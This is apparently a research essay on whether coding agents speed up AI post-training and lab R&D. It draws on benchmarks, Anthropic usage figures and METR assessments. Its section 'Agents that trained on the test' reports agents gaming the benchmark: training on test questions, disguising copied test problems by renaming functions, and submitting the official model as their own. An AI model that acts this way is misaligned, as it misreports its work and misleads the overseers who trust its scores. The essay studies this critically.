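A purchased task costs $200 to $2,000, enough to pay for two to 20 hours of an engineer's time. If 50 minutes of that had to remain human checking, agents could make the work at most 2.4 times as fast for the cheapest tasks and 24 times as fast for the most expensive, even if they did everything else instantly. The true limits could be lower, because the 50 minutes cover only repairs to a set that people had already reviewed.

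### Tests written by models

Models can also write tests to improve a verifier, but these tests tend to be too strict. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) examined 30 tasks with tests written by a language model. The first drafts of the tests rejected 68% of correct solutions from one coding model and 81% from another, often because they required details of the reference solution. Automatic refinement cut these rates by 34 and 32 percentage points, but it also raised the share of wrong solutions accepted by 16 to 17.5 points. J, the share of correct solutions accepted minus the share of wrong solutions accepted, therefore rose by only about 0.18 and 0.15.

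*SWEPatchTest* (2026) found a similar trade-off, across 619 tasks, in tests that agents wrote while repairing code. The tests best at catching wrong solutions caught 89% of them but accepted only half of the correct ones, which gives a J of about 0.39. Someone building a task usually has a finished solution to work from, which should help, but it also makes the model more likely to copy that solution's details into the tests.

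Running the tests on the reference solution catches the crudest mistakes. In Rajan's experiments with an older model, 62% of the tests written to repair a task failed on the reference solution. He discarded those and had a model judge whether each remaining test would block a known wrong solution. He could check 42 of the tests the model approved by running the code, and the model was wrong about 16 of them. When he relied on running the code instead of the model's judgment, the process produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong solutions in SWE-smith's training data.

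Yu and colleagues' stricter tests show that passing this check isn't enough. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that the researchers inspected all 500 tasks by hand, found 53 with new tests tied to the reference solution, and revised or removed them. *SWE-Universe* (2026), which generates coding environments on a very large scale, also reports that some tests don't match their task descriptions.

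### Scoring guides applied by models

Developers may have no test to run on a legal memo or a medical answer, so they write a scoring guide and have a model apply it. These model judges tend to be too lenient, while programs that compare answers tend to be too strict. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes this pattern and proposes having a quick program score every answer and a small model review some of those it rejects.

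*Checking the Checkers* measures a weak judge's errors against the verdicts of a panel of leading models. The judge wrongly accepted 10.3% of criteria and wrongly rejected 6.8% with medical scoring guides, compared with 19.8% and 4.4% with science guides. These error rates are much lower than those for generated tests, but the panel's verdicts could be wrong too.

During training with the weak medical judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't really meet rose from 39% to 65%. Training with a strong judge prevented this rise, but even then, judges who weren't given the guide preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of the prompts. Improving the judge doesn't fix this, because the model had learned to satisfy a guide that didn't describe a good answer.

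A lab also can't simply replace five engineers with five models, because models tend to make the same mistakes. In one study covered by the survey, nine leading model judges together provided only about as much information as two independent ones.

### Agents that look for flaws

Agents have done better at finding faults in existing tasks. The AI-assisted review of FrontierMath uncovered errors that the expert vetting had missed. In the *Echoverse* project, agents found controls that people could use but agents couldn't, a fault that human testers easily overlook. Pandya and colleagues report that two rounds of repairing such faults in the holiday rental application raised the trained model's score there from 16.2% to 38.5%. Part of the rise may come from changes in the tasks, since each version of the application had its own set.

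The search is also cheap. Rajan spent about $14 on model calls to check 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, or about 30 cents per task. But the result depends on which model does the search. Claude Sonnet 4 found passing solutions that behaved differently from the reference for 22% of the tasks, while the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them for 58%. A task that looks safe today may therefore need another check when a stronger model trains on it.

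People still catch things that agents miss. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, overly lenient tests were the problem engineers named most often in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents' review found them in 4.1%. In the SWE-Gym audit, two researchers who didn't know the models' verdicts reviewed 45 of the faults models had flagged, and both agreed on 33. But a later check of 79 tasks the models had cleared found only two with faulty tests.

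Fixing the faults was harder. Zhang and colleagues had models try to add the missing requirement to a prompt without giving away the solution, and only 184 of 588 attempts passed the next audit. They discarded the rest, as a laboratory with plenty of spare tasks can, but a laboratory that has paid a specialist $2,000 for a task has more reason to ask a person to fix it.

### Coding, expertise and judgment

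How much of the checking agents can take over depends on whether running code can settle the question.

| Question | What it takes to answer | Can running code settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the reference solution pass? | coding | yes |
| Does a known wrong solution fail? | coding | yes |
| Does the prompt ask for everything the tests check? | reading it as a user would | partly |
| Does the scoring guide describe good work? | expertise in the field | no |
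| Is this skill worth training? | judgment about the model and its users | no |

In mathematics, automating the checking of proofs can shift people's work to checking the problem statements. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* calls checking ordinary written proofs extremely labor-intensive. A program can check every step of a proof written in Lean, a programming language for proofs, but someone still has to make sure that the Lean statement means the same as the original problem. Epoch AI used AI to translate 18 of its 68 problems into Lean and then reviewed the translations, but warned that its staff aren't Lean experts.

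Expertise matters most in the areas laboratories are now expanding into, such as office work. Barber and Denain write that creating good tasks takes different skills from building environments, which mostly takes engineering. One founder told them that knowing the field and how to prompt a model matters more than machine learning skills. A researcher added that builders need to know how people use these tools. Another researcher thought that a heavy user of coding agents might be better than an AI researcher at telling what models can't yet do.

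Models may take over more of this judgment as they improve, and some already help decide whether a prompt is fair. But so far, the evidence that agents save labor is strongest for the first two questions in the table. Neither the audits nor the interviews show how much of a task builder's day goes to the other three.

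## Whether agents can carry out post-training by themselves

Some experiments give an agent the whole post-training job instead of one step. The agent gets a base model and a target, and must find data, write the training code, run it and decide what to try next. If agents could do all of this well, they would save far more labor than agents that only help people build environments.

### Ten hours on one GPU

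*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives coding agents 28 post-training jobs, one for each combination of four base models and seven benchmarks. The models are small, with 1.7 to 4 billion weights. For each job, the agent has ten hours, internet access and one H100 (a powerful Nvidia GPU), but no starter code, training data or suggested settings. It can run the benchmark at any time to check its progress. It may not train on the test questions, change the scoring program or start from any other model. A language model then reviews the agent's code, and a run that used forbidden data or models gets the base model's score.

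The overall score is a weighted average that gives more weight to benchmarks where the developers' own post-training adds fewer points. Competition math (AIME) therefore has about three times the weight of function calling (writing a correct command to another program). The table shows the best agent in the original paper, Claude Opus 4.6, and a later agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose results *TrainExplorer* (2026) reprints from the benchmark's public releases. All scores are averages over the four models.

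| Benchmark | Base model | Base model shown examples | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official post-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition math) | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 29.2 |
| GSM8K (school math) | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 69.5 | 87.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 30.1 | 36.2 |
| HumanEval (short Python functions) | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 64.0 | 71.5 |
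| BFCL (function calling) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 94.4 | 85.0 |
| ArenaHard (creative writing) | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 26.4 | 70.2 |
| HealthBench (health advice) | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 27.4 | 43.3 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 36.2 | 51.1 |

Opus 4.6 tripled the base models' average, but much of that gain was easy to get. Base models score 8.5% on GPQA, where random guessing would get 25%, because they often don't give their answers in the required format. Showing them a few examples in the prompt raises their overall average to 18.1% without any training. Opus 4.6 beat that by about five points, all of which came from function calling under the benchmark's weighting. On the other six benchmarks combined, ten hours of work by the agent did no better than a few examples in the prompt.

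Running Opus 4.6 on all 28 jobs cost $600 to $750 in model fees and up to $840 in GPU time, or roughly $50 to $57 per job. That would pay for about half an hour of an engineer's time at the $100 an hour Ryan Greenblatt assumes.

### One run from start to finish

Rank and colleagues published a condensed log of Claude Opus 4.5 training Google's Gemma-3-4B base model for HumanEval. The agent first checked the clock and the GPU, then tested the untrained model on 20 problems, none of which the model solved.

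The agent searched the web for a public dataset of programming examples and wrote a fine-tuning script. The script used LoRA, which saves memory by training a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The agent also wrote a filter that used a list of more than 70 names to remove any example that defined a function from the test.

The agent then made the mistake of starting two passes through 203,178 examples, which would have taken about 15 hours. The run timed out after nearly six hours, 38% of the way through, and left the agent with just under four hours. It cut the data to 20,000 examples and made a single pass, and that run finished.

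The trained model wouldn't load for testing because a configuration file was missing. The agent worked out that the file was for preparing images, which Gemma 3 also handles, and downloaded it. The model then solved 28.7% of 150 problems. With 48 minutes left, the agent trained again, making two passes over 30,000 examples, and the score rose to 37.3%.

The whole run took nine hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in model fees, plus about $25 for the GPU. Better prompt formatting couldn't easily have produced this gain, since the same base model solves only 0.5% of the problems when shown examples. The log shows that the agent can find data, debug software and change its plan without help. But an engineer who looked at the progress bar in the first few minutes would have saved more than half the available time. Wasting the same amount of time on the 512 GPUs that trained INTELLECT-3 would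 have cost about $5,900 at $2 per GPU-hour.

### Beating the official models on narrow targets

In three cases, an agent's model beat the developer's released version. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's version. On the same benchmark, an agent trained SmolLM3-3B to 91%, compared with 84% for Hugging Face's version. In the third case, the agent's model scored 33% on GPQA, compared with 31% for the developer's, but that difference is too small to mean much on a test of 448 questions.

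The function-calling result has held up, with GPT-5.6 Sol averaging nine points above the official models across all four base models. But the official models also have to chat, reason, write code and refuse harmful requests, while the agent trained a separate model for each test. Rank and colleagues point out that ten hours of training on function calling alone produces a more specialized model, but they didn't measure what else that model could still do.

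Official post-training takes thousands of GPU-hours and teams of experts, so an agent that falls short of 51.1% in ten hours hasn't necessarily done worse than a person would under the same limits. The benchmark has no results from engineers working under those limits, so its scores can't be used to estimate how much labor an agent saves.

### Rapid gains since the first results

The best score rose quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9%, Opus 4.5 scored 17.1% two months later, and Opus 4.6 reached 23.2%. The version of *PostTrainBench* for ICML, a machine learning conference, reports 27.9% for the best agent. *TrainExplorer* reprints results in which Opus 4.8 scored 32.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 36.2%.

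Rank and colleagues predicted that agents would reach about 30% fairly easily, just by teaching the base models to follow instructions and format their answers. They thought going further would probably take distillation from stronger models, RL or new methods. GPT-5.6 Sol has now passed 30%. Its 18-point lead over prompting with examples is spread across all seven benchmarks, and function calling accounts for only about seven of those points.

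About 60% of the remaining gap to the official models comes from competition math and creative writing. Creative writing has no checkable answer, so better automatic scoring may not help much. Laboratories first used RL on a large scale for competition math, but the agents in the original paper rarely tried RL.

### Staying with the first method

Every agent that Rank and colleagues tested relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning. Only Claude models used reinforcement learning, always after fine-tuning and with simple checks of the final answer. Sonnet 4.6 used it in a third of its jobs and Opus 4.6 in 3%. Agents rewrote the same script up to ten times with different data or settings instead of changing methods. Many stopped long before the ten-hour limit.

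*TrainExplorer* measured this habit by counting how often an agent changed its training objective or data source from one training run to the next. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did so 9.5% of the time. The paper also introduces a system that picks candidate methods from a library of more than 300 research papers, then changes one part of the training process at a time to tell which change helped. This system made such a change 37.5% of the time. When both used GLM-5.2 as the underlying model, it scored 39.0% and Claude Code scored 31.7%.

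Planning and making only one change at a time both seem to help. In tests on the smallest base model, the score fell from 37.8% to 32.5% without the planning step and to 34.2% when the system could change several things at once. So a model may already be able to carry out better experiments than it chooses by default. But people designed the procedure and decided how to select the papers, which is part of a researcher's work.

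*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found similar weaknesses in frontier models. Some agents tried one recipe after another without looking at which questions the model got wrong. Others left the setting for the end-of-text marker unchanged, so the trained model didn't stop generating text at the right point. A few never submitted a model in the required format.

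Training can partly remove these habits. Gao and colleagues collected post-training sessions run by frontier models, removed those that showed these faults or produced no improvement, and fine-tuned an open model with 35 billion weights on the remaining 324. Its PostTrainBench score rose from 13.1% to 30.0%, slightly above GPT-5.5's 27.8% in the same setup. All the agents received written guidance based on human experience, and the researchers had downloaded useful datasets in advance, so the scores don't reflect fully independent work.

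### Agents that trained on the test

Agents also raised their scores by breaking the rules. In a later round of tests, the reviewing model flagged 23 runs for using test data. One agent loaded all 448 GPQA questions, repeated them ten times, and wrote in a code comment that the purpose was to overfit. Opus 4.6 copied test problems into its training data and in one case added "_custom" to the function names, which made the copying harder to spot. Kimi K2.5, whose own attempts had produced garbage, submitted the official post-trained model instead.

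Some violations seem to happen because the agent forgets a rule. Two and a half hours into one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max wrote that it wasn't allowed to generate training data with the OpenAI account provided for scoring. After hours of failed training, it did so. Rank and colleagues think the rule was probably no longer in the model's context window.

Opus 4.6 had both the highest overall score and the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues take this as a sign that more capable agents are better at finding exploits. But their results are mixed, because Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score and no flags. Eight of Opus 4.6's flags were on HumanEval, which it attempted only 12 times. Flagged runs get the base model's score, which may be why Opus 4.6 did worse on HumanEval than the older Opus 4.5.

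This is reward hacking by the agent running the training, and it gives people more to check. A laboratory that trusted such a score would think a dataset or method had worked when the model had only memorized the test. The reviewing model helps, but Rank and colleagues warn that it can miss violations or flag runs that broke no rules.

### An open research problem with a fixed score

Anthropic has reported a project in which agents based on Claude did research instead of applying known methods. They studied whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one, which matters for AI safety because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The agents worked in parallel, proposing hypotheses, running experiments and sharing their findings with each other.

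The score was the share of a performance gap that a method recovered:

share recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is how well the weak supervisor does on its own, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap between floor and ceiling in roughly a week, while the agents recovered 97%. If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, for example, those results would correspond to scores of about 64.6% and 79.4%.

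The agents worked for 800 hours in total, about ten times as long as two people working a normal week, so the comparison doesn't show that an agent is better than a researcher hour for hour. But the agents used about $18,000 of compute, while 800 hours of a researcher's time would cost $80,000 at $100 an hour. A laboratory can also start more agents far more easily than it can hire more researchers.

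A more serious limitation is that the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Small experiments can mislead human researchers too, but agents that run hundreds of hours of experiments against one score have more chances to find methods that work only in that setting. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, though Anthropic says the agents designed every experiment themselves within those limits.

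Anthropic has also tested whether models can choose a direction within an investigation. It collected 129 moments from early 2026 when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unproductive detour. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's in 64% of cases, and Opus 4.5's better in 51%. This suggests that newer models would avoid more of these mistakes. It doesn't show that Mythos Preview has better judgment than the researchers overall, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher's choice left room for improvement.

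### Choosing and building the target

Rank and colleagues ask whether agents can do the technical work "given a clear objective and limited compute" (quoted in Import AI's *ImportAI 449*). In much of the work that premise 2 describes, people first have to produce the clear objective. PostTrainBench gives its agents a finished benchmark and a working scoring program, which are much of what laboratories pay environment builders for.

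Gao and colleagues generated 281 practice targets automatically, but they started from datasets and evaluations that people had already created. Their approach can't produce a target for a skill that nobody yet knows how to test.

The agents also did little work on RL environments, the kind of work the argument about coding agents depends on. They mostly fine-tuned models on public examples, and when they used RL, the answers were easy to check. PostTrainBench scores therefore don't show whether agents are good at building environments.

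Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* page describes the combined score as reflecting broad competence at post-training. The score covers several subjects and base models, but each job trains a model for a single test. A laboratory has to improve many skills in one model, and training one skill can damage another. Laboratories also work with much larger models, so an agent can't try ten versions of a script in an afternoon, and choosing the right experiment matters more.

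A closer test would start with a weakness observed in a model. The agent would build the tasks and the verifier as well as train the model, and people would score the trained model on similar work that the agent had never seen. Mechanize's figure of about one engineer-week per environment would give a rough human time for comparison.

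## Whether faster coding has sped up progress inside the labs

Premise 5 is that faster coding speeds up overall progress. Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic. Its models are improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, according to an outside estimate from November 2026. AI probably caused most of that acceleration, but nobody has published how much of it came from post-training.

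### What Anthropic has measured

Anthropic's figures on its use of Claude measure several different things.

| Figure | Period | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 8x | second quarter of 2026, compared with 2024 | lines of code merged per engineer per day |
| over 80% | May 2026 | share of merged code that Claude wrote |
| 4x | March 2026 | median self-estimate of output with AI, compared with no AI, among 130 research staff |
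| 12x | October 2026 | average self-estimate in informal polls about the best internal model |
| 26% | August 2026 | share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" |

Code per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024. It started to rise in 2025, when Claude began running code as well as suggesting it. Anthropic says the 8x figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

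Some of that code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. Without AI, though, Anthropic would probably have put up with most of the errors, so AI didn't save it four years of work.

The 26% comes from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale developed by Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the levels. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, it works without any human involvement. Anthropic examined internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to rate the work. Claude led less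 than 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. In August, more than 90% was at level 3 or above, and no measured area had reached level 5.

Anthropic concedes that there is no standard method for such ratings and that having AI evaluate AI's work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The index also measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If an engineer spends a day supervising a task that would have taken a day to do by hand, the index rises but the work gets done no faster. Because the 26% covers all of Anthropic's AI research and development, it doesn't show whether Claude leads a larger share of the work on environments, data and evaluation than of other work.

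### What eight times as much code implies

A note that METR (2026) published in July tries to use how much coding has sped up to estimate how much research has sped up. Its author, Thomas Kwa, stresses that the conclusions are his own and that others at METR disagree.

Suppose engineers used to spend half their time coding and half on other work, such as planning experiments. By Amdahl's law, faster coding could then at most double their results. If each result still needed the same amount of code, their code output could at most double too. An eightfold rise in code therefore means that engineers now write more code per result.

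How much more code engineers write depends on how easily code can replace other work. An elasticity of substitution can measure this, as it does for labor and compute. The table uses the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formula with equal weights, on the assumption that engineers divide their time as productively as possible.

| Elasticity between code and other work | Coding speedup needed for 8x code | Share of time then spent coding | Research output per engineer |
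|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.7x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.8x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.9x |

In the top row, coding has become extremely fast, but most of the extra code has little value. In the bottom row, coding has sped up much less, but extra code is worth more, so engineers spend most of their time coding. The gain in research is nearly the same in both cases.

This calculation probably gives too high a figure because it counts each new line as being as good as an old one. The result also depends on how much of their time engineers originally spent coding. If it had been only a quarter, the middle row would give 1.7x.

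### Self-estimates and experiments

The March poll tried to exclude extra work by asking about projects that people would have done anyway. Anthropic still thinks the true gain was somewhat below 4x. Ryan Greenblatt, who had no internal data, guessed a far lower 1.55x for serial labor acceleration, the factor by which all staff would have to work faster to do as well without AI. For research engineering alone, he guessed 1.75x. In his post for Redwood Research, he complained that Anthropic hadn't published the question or said how long people spent answering it. He also thought that employees who had thought carefully about it would put the acceleration closer to 1.5x than to 4x.

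An earlier survey had similar problems. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report, which assessed the dangers of automated research. METR found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion and that its staff survey provided little evidence. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and METR's previous research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also criticized the report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

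According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the 12x figure comes from Slack polls and is about double what staff reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and individual gains don't add up to the same gain for the company.

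Experiments would be more reliable, but they have become harder to run. In early 2025, METR found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers take about 20% longer to finish tasks. METR began a second experiment that August, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes its results as unreliable. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, so the study probably lost the people who benefited most from AI. The researchers also couldn't reliably measure how much time developers spent on tasks when they ran several agents at once.

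METR has since tried comparing two models, so that nobody has to work without AI. In a task close to post-training work, participants had eight hours of active time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that those assigned to Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those assigned to Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8x. That is a large difference between two models released in the same year, but the study was a pilot and, as in PostTrainBench, participants started with a clear measure of success.

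### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

The best evidence on results comes from METR staff who worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from August to October 2026. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and compute, and internal surveys, and conducted about 15 interviews.

METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After considering other evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR as saying that it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3x or 3x.

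The result depends on how METR analyzed the scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4x. METR says the 1.4x figure is lower possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

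METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the current acceleration in AI progress. It guesses that about 80% of the acceleration is due to AI, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Interviewees said that AI mostly helped researchers and rarely made important contributions by itself.

If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, it makes overall progress 1.8 times as fast. By Greenblatt's formula, that would take a serial labor acceleration of about 4.2x. This is well above his guess of 1.55x, although he made that guess in April and Anthropic's models had improved by October. An overall speedup of 1.3x, the low end of METR's range, would take a serial labor acceleration of about 1.75x. METR's evidence therefore makes a large speedup more likely but doesn't rule out one close to Greenblatt's estimate.

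Anthropic's estimates had been somewhat lower. Its public Risk Report in August described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2x and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97x from one of the indicators in that version. In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5x or more, thezvi reports. The exact number matters to Anthropic because its safety policy treats a doubling as a "dramatic acceleration".

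Public models show less of a change in pace. Epoch AI's index rose by about 14 points a year between September 2024 and September 2026, close to the 15 points a year Epoch had measured up to the end of 2025.

### Why progress rose less than the amount of code

Much of the extra code probably adds little value. Engineers do the most valuable work first, so when coding gets faster, they move on to tools and repairs that weren't worth their time before. The amount of code can therefore rise eightfold while the amount of research rises less than threefold, even if all the code works.

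People also have to check what the agents produce. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review is already the constraint at Anthropic. Claude now also reviews every proposed change, but in a retrospective test, its review would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past failures of Anthropic's claude.ai website. At OpenAI, more than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours required human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), so engineers can't simply start many such tasks and leave them unattended.

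Compute could limit the gain as well. In Greenblatt's formula, which keeps compute fixed, a 2.8x gain in output across the research staff makes overall progress only about 1.5 times as fast. METR saw no evidence that a shortage of experiment compute, training compute or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident in this because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment. Even if METR is right, a lab could keep progressing but more slowly than it would with more compute.

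Finally, work takes time to reach the public. An environment built in June can't improve a model that finished training in May, and a finished model may stay inside the company for months. METR's data included three unreleased models whose training ended between July and October 2026. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration to 1.9x, from 1.7x in the Claude Haiku 5.5 system card. This delay may explain part of the difference between Anthropic's internal scores and Epoch AI's steady trend. The difference may also be partly because Epoch AI tracks the best model from any company, while METR measured only Anthropic's models.

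### Whether post-training is what sped up

None of these figures measures post-training alone. The code counts cover the whole company, the March poll covers several research teams, and METR's estimate covers the finished models, which combine gains from pretraining and post-training. Faster progress at Anthropic therefore supports the general claim that AI can speed up AI research, but it doesn't show that most of the speedup came from building environments and verifiers.

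Epoch AI found that the acceleration that began in 2024 was concentrated in programming and mathematics. This fits the argument, because programs can check answers in those fields and reinforcement learning works best there. But Anthropic's index is also skewed toward tasks that are easy to check, so it wouldn't show slower progress elsewhere. Better pretraining data can also improve coding and mathematics, so the pattern doesn't separate the effects of pretraining and post-training.

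Anthropic has more direct evidence. It gave METR separate historical data on pretraining and reinforcement learning, including the compute used in each area and AI's effect on each team. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that revealing exactly what drives the speedup would harm the company commercially and could show other companies how to go faster.

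## How much faster environment building would raise the pace of progress

Anthropic hasn't published its separate figures for pretraining and RL, so outsiders can only estimate how much post-training adds to a speedup. The five premises give the inputs for a rough estimate: how much of AI research is post-training, how strongly each kind of research depends on labor, and how much faster labor becomes. Nobody has measured any of these well, so the results are illustrative.

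### Two kinds of research

Greenblatt's formula for Redwood Research uses one labor exponent, 0.55, for all AI research. If premise 3 is right and post-training research needs less compute, its exponent should be higher than other research's. Suppose the exponent is 0.7 for post-training research and 0.3 for other research, the ends of the range Greenblatt considers somewhat plausible. If all labor becomes four times as fast and compute stays fixed, post-training research becomes 2.64 times as fast (4^0.7) and other research 1.52 times as fast (4^0.3).

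The speed of algorithmic progress is the average of these two numbers, weighted by each kind's share of research. As in Greenblatt's calculation, a third of overall progress comes from larger training runs, which faster staff don't affect:

overall progress = 2/3 × [p × L^0.7 + (1−p) × L^0.3] + 1/3

Here L is the labor speedup and p is post-training's share of research.

| Post-training's share | Algorithmic progress, labor 4x | Overall progress, labor 4x | Algorithmic progress, labor 1.8x | Overall progress, labor 1.8x |
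|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.85 | 1.57 | 1.29 | 1.19 |
| 50% | 2.08 | 1.72 | 1.35 | 1.23 |
| 70% | 2.30 | 1.87 | 1.41 | 1.28 |

The 4x case assumes that the median self-estimate of Anthropic's research staff in March 2026 is accurate. The 1.8x case is close to several lower estimates. Greenblatt guessed 1.75x for research engineering. Thomas Kwa's note for METR gives 1.84x to 2.08x if AI writes 1.83 times as many lines as a person would for the same function and speeds up important code less than unimportant code. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) gave median estimates of 1.4x to 2x for the gain in the value of their work. Their median estimate for the gain in speed was 3x, which METR expects to overstate the gain in value.

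Most of the speedup in this calculation comes from post-training. With a 50% share and labor four times as fast, post-training accounts for about three quarters of the gain. If agents sped up only post-training labor, overall progress would be about 1.55 times as fast, or 1.17 times as fast in the 1.8x case.

### Which assumption matters most

The next table starts from the case with a 50% share and 4x labor, where overall progress is 1.72 times as fast, and changes one assumption at a time.

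| Assumption | Range | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| Labor speedup | 1.8x to 4x | 1.23 to 1.72 |
| Labor exponent for post-training | 0.3 to 0.7 | 1.34 to 1.72 |
| Share of progress from larger training runs | one half to one sixth | 1.54 to 1.90 |
| Post-training's share of research | 30% to 70% | 1.57 to 1.87 |

The labor speedup matters most over these ranges. It has to be measured across all the work, including the time people spend checking verifiers, so by Amdahl's law it can be far smaller than the speedup in coding.

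Post-training's share of research matters only if the two exponents differ. If both are 0.3, overall progress is 1.34 times as fast regardless of that share. Premise 1 therefore supports the argument only if premise 3 is also true.

The calculation also holds compute fixed, though Kwa notes that compute is tripling every year. With exponents of 0.3 for labor and 0.7 for compute, a year of this growth makes other research 2.16 times as fast, a larger gain than from a fourfold labor speedup. But laboratories have been adding compute for years, so this growth is part of the existing trend.

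### What free labor would buy

In the Cobb-Douglas formula, extra labor can make up for missing compute. Training on tasks is less flexible, because someone has to build each task and the model then has to attempt it many times. Suppose each task needs a fixed amount of labor and compute, and costs L to build and C to train on. If labor became free, the same budget would buy 1 + L/C times as many tasks.

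| Cost to build | Compute to train on it | Tasks if building costs a quarter as much | Tasks if building is free |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $100 | 3.1x | 11x |
| $1,000 | $1,000 | 1.6x | 2x |
| $1,000 | $2,400 | 1.3x | 1.4x |
| $1,000 | $10,000 | 1.07x | 1.1x |

The $2,400 is Mechanize's estimate for five training runs, and $100 is toward the low end of Greenblatt's range. If the lower figure is right, coding agents could greatly increase the supply of tasks, but if Mechanize's is right, even free labor would increase it by only 40%.

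The last row matches what Greenblatt expected for a laboratory's overall spending. In the comments on his Redwood Research post, he guessed that spending on environments would be about a tenth of spending on RL compute. He argued that companies have an established way to buy more compute, but that it is hard to increase spending on environments quickly and still spend it well. He also thought Mechanize had overestimated spending on the average environment by perhaps ten times or more, partly because the prices AI companies charge customers can easily be three times what the compute costs them.

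Labs that use tasks for fine-tuning may be closer to the first row, because one successful attempt at a task can be enough to learn from. A founder told Barber and Denain that labs behind the frontier are more interested in using tasks for fine-tuning, because large-scale RL is hard to set up. Cheaper tasks might therefore help these labs catch up more than they help the leaders advance.

### How a labor limit becomes a compute limit

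In the $100 case, labor is 91% of the cost of a task at first. Halving the cost of building from $1,000 to $500 lets the same budget buy 83% more tasks. Once agents have brought that cost down to $100, halving it again buys only 33% more, and going from $25 to $12.50 buys 11% more.

If a laboratory divides its budget well, each input's share of the cost shows how much a little more of that input would add. This work therefore shifts from labor-limited to compute-limited when building a task costs less than training on it. In the $100 case, that happens after the cost of building falls tenfold. In the $2,400 case, the work is already compute-limited without any help from agents.

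Longer tasks make the change come sooner, because each attempt uses more compute. Cheaper computing delays it. Mechanize expects laboratories to spend more on building each task as the compute for it grows. Its examples include running a mock online shop and optimizing a data center under realistic workloads. If both costs rise in proportion, labor's share stays the same, so the change might not happen at all.

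The table also assumes that a laboratory can use its savings on labor to buy more computing power. A laboratory that can't get more chips may not be able to train on any of the extra tasks. Its best use of cheap labor would be to replace weak tasks with better ones.

### Scarce experts and better tasks

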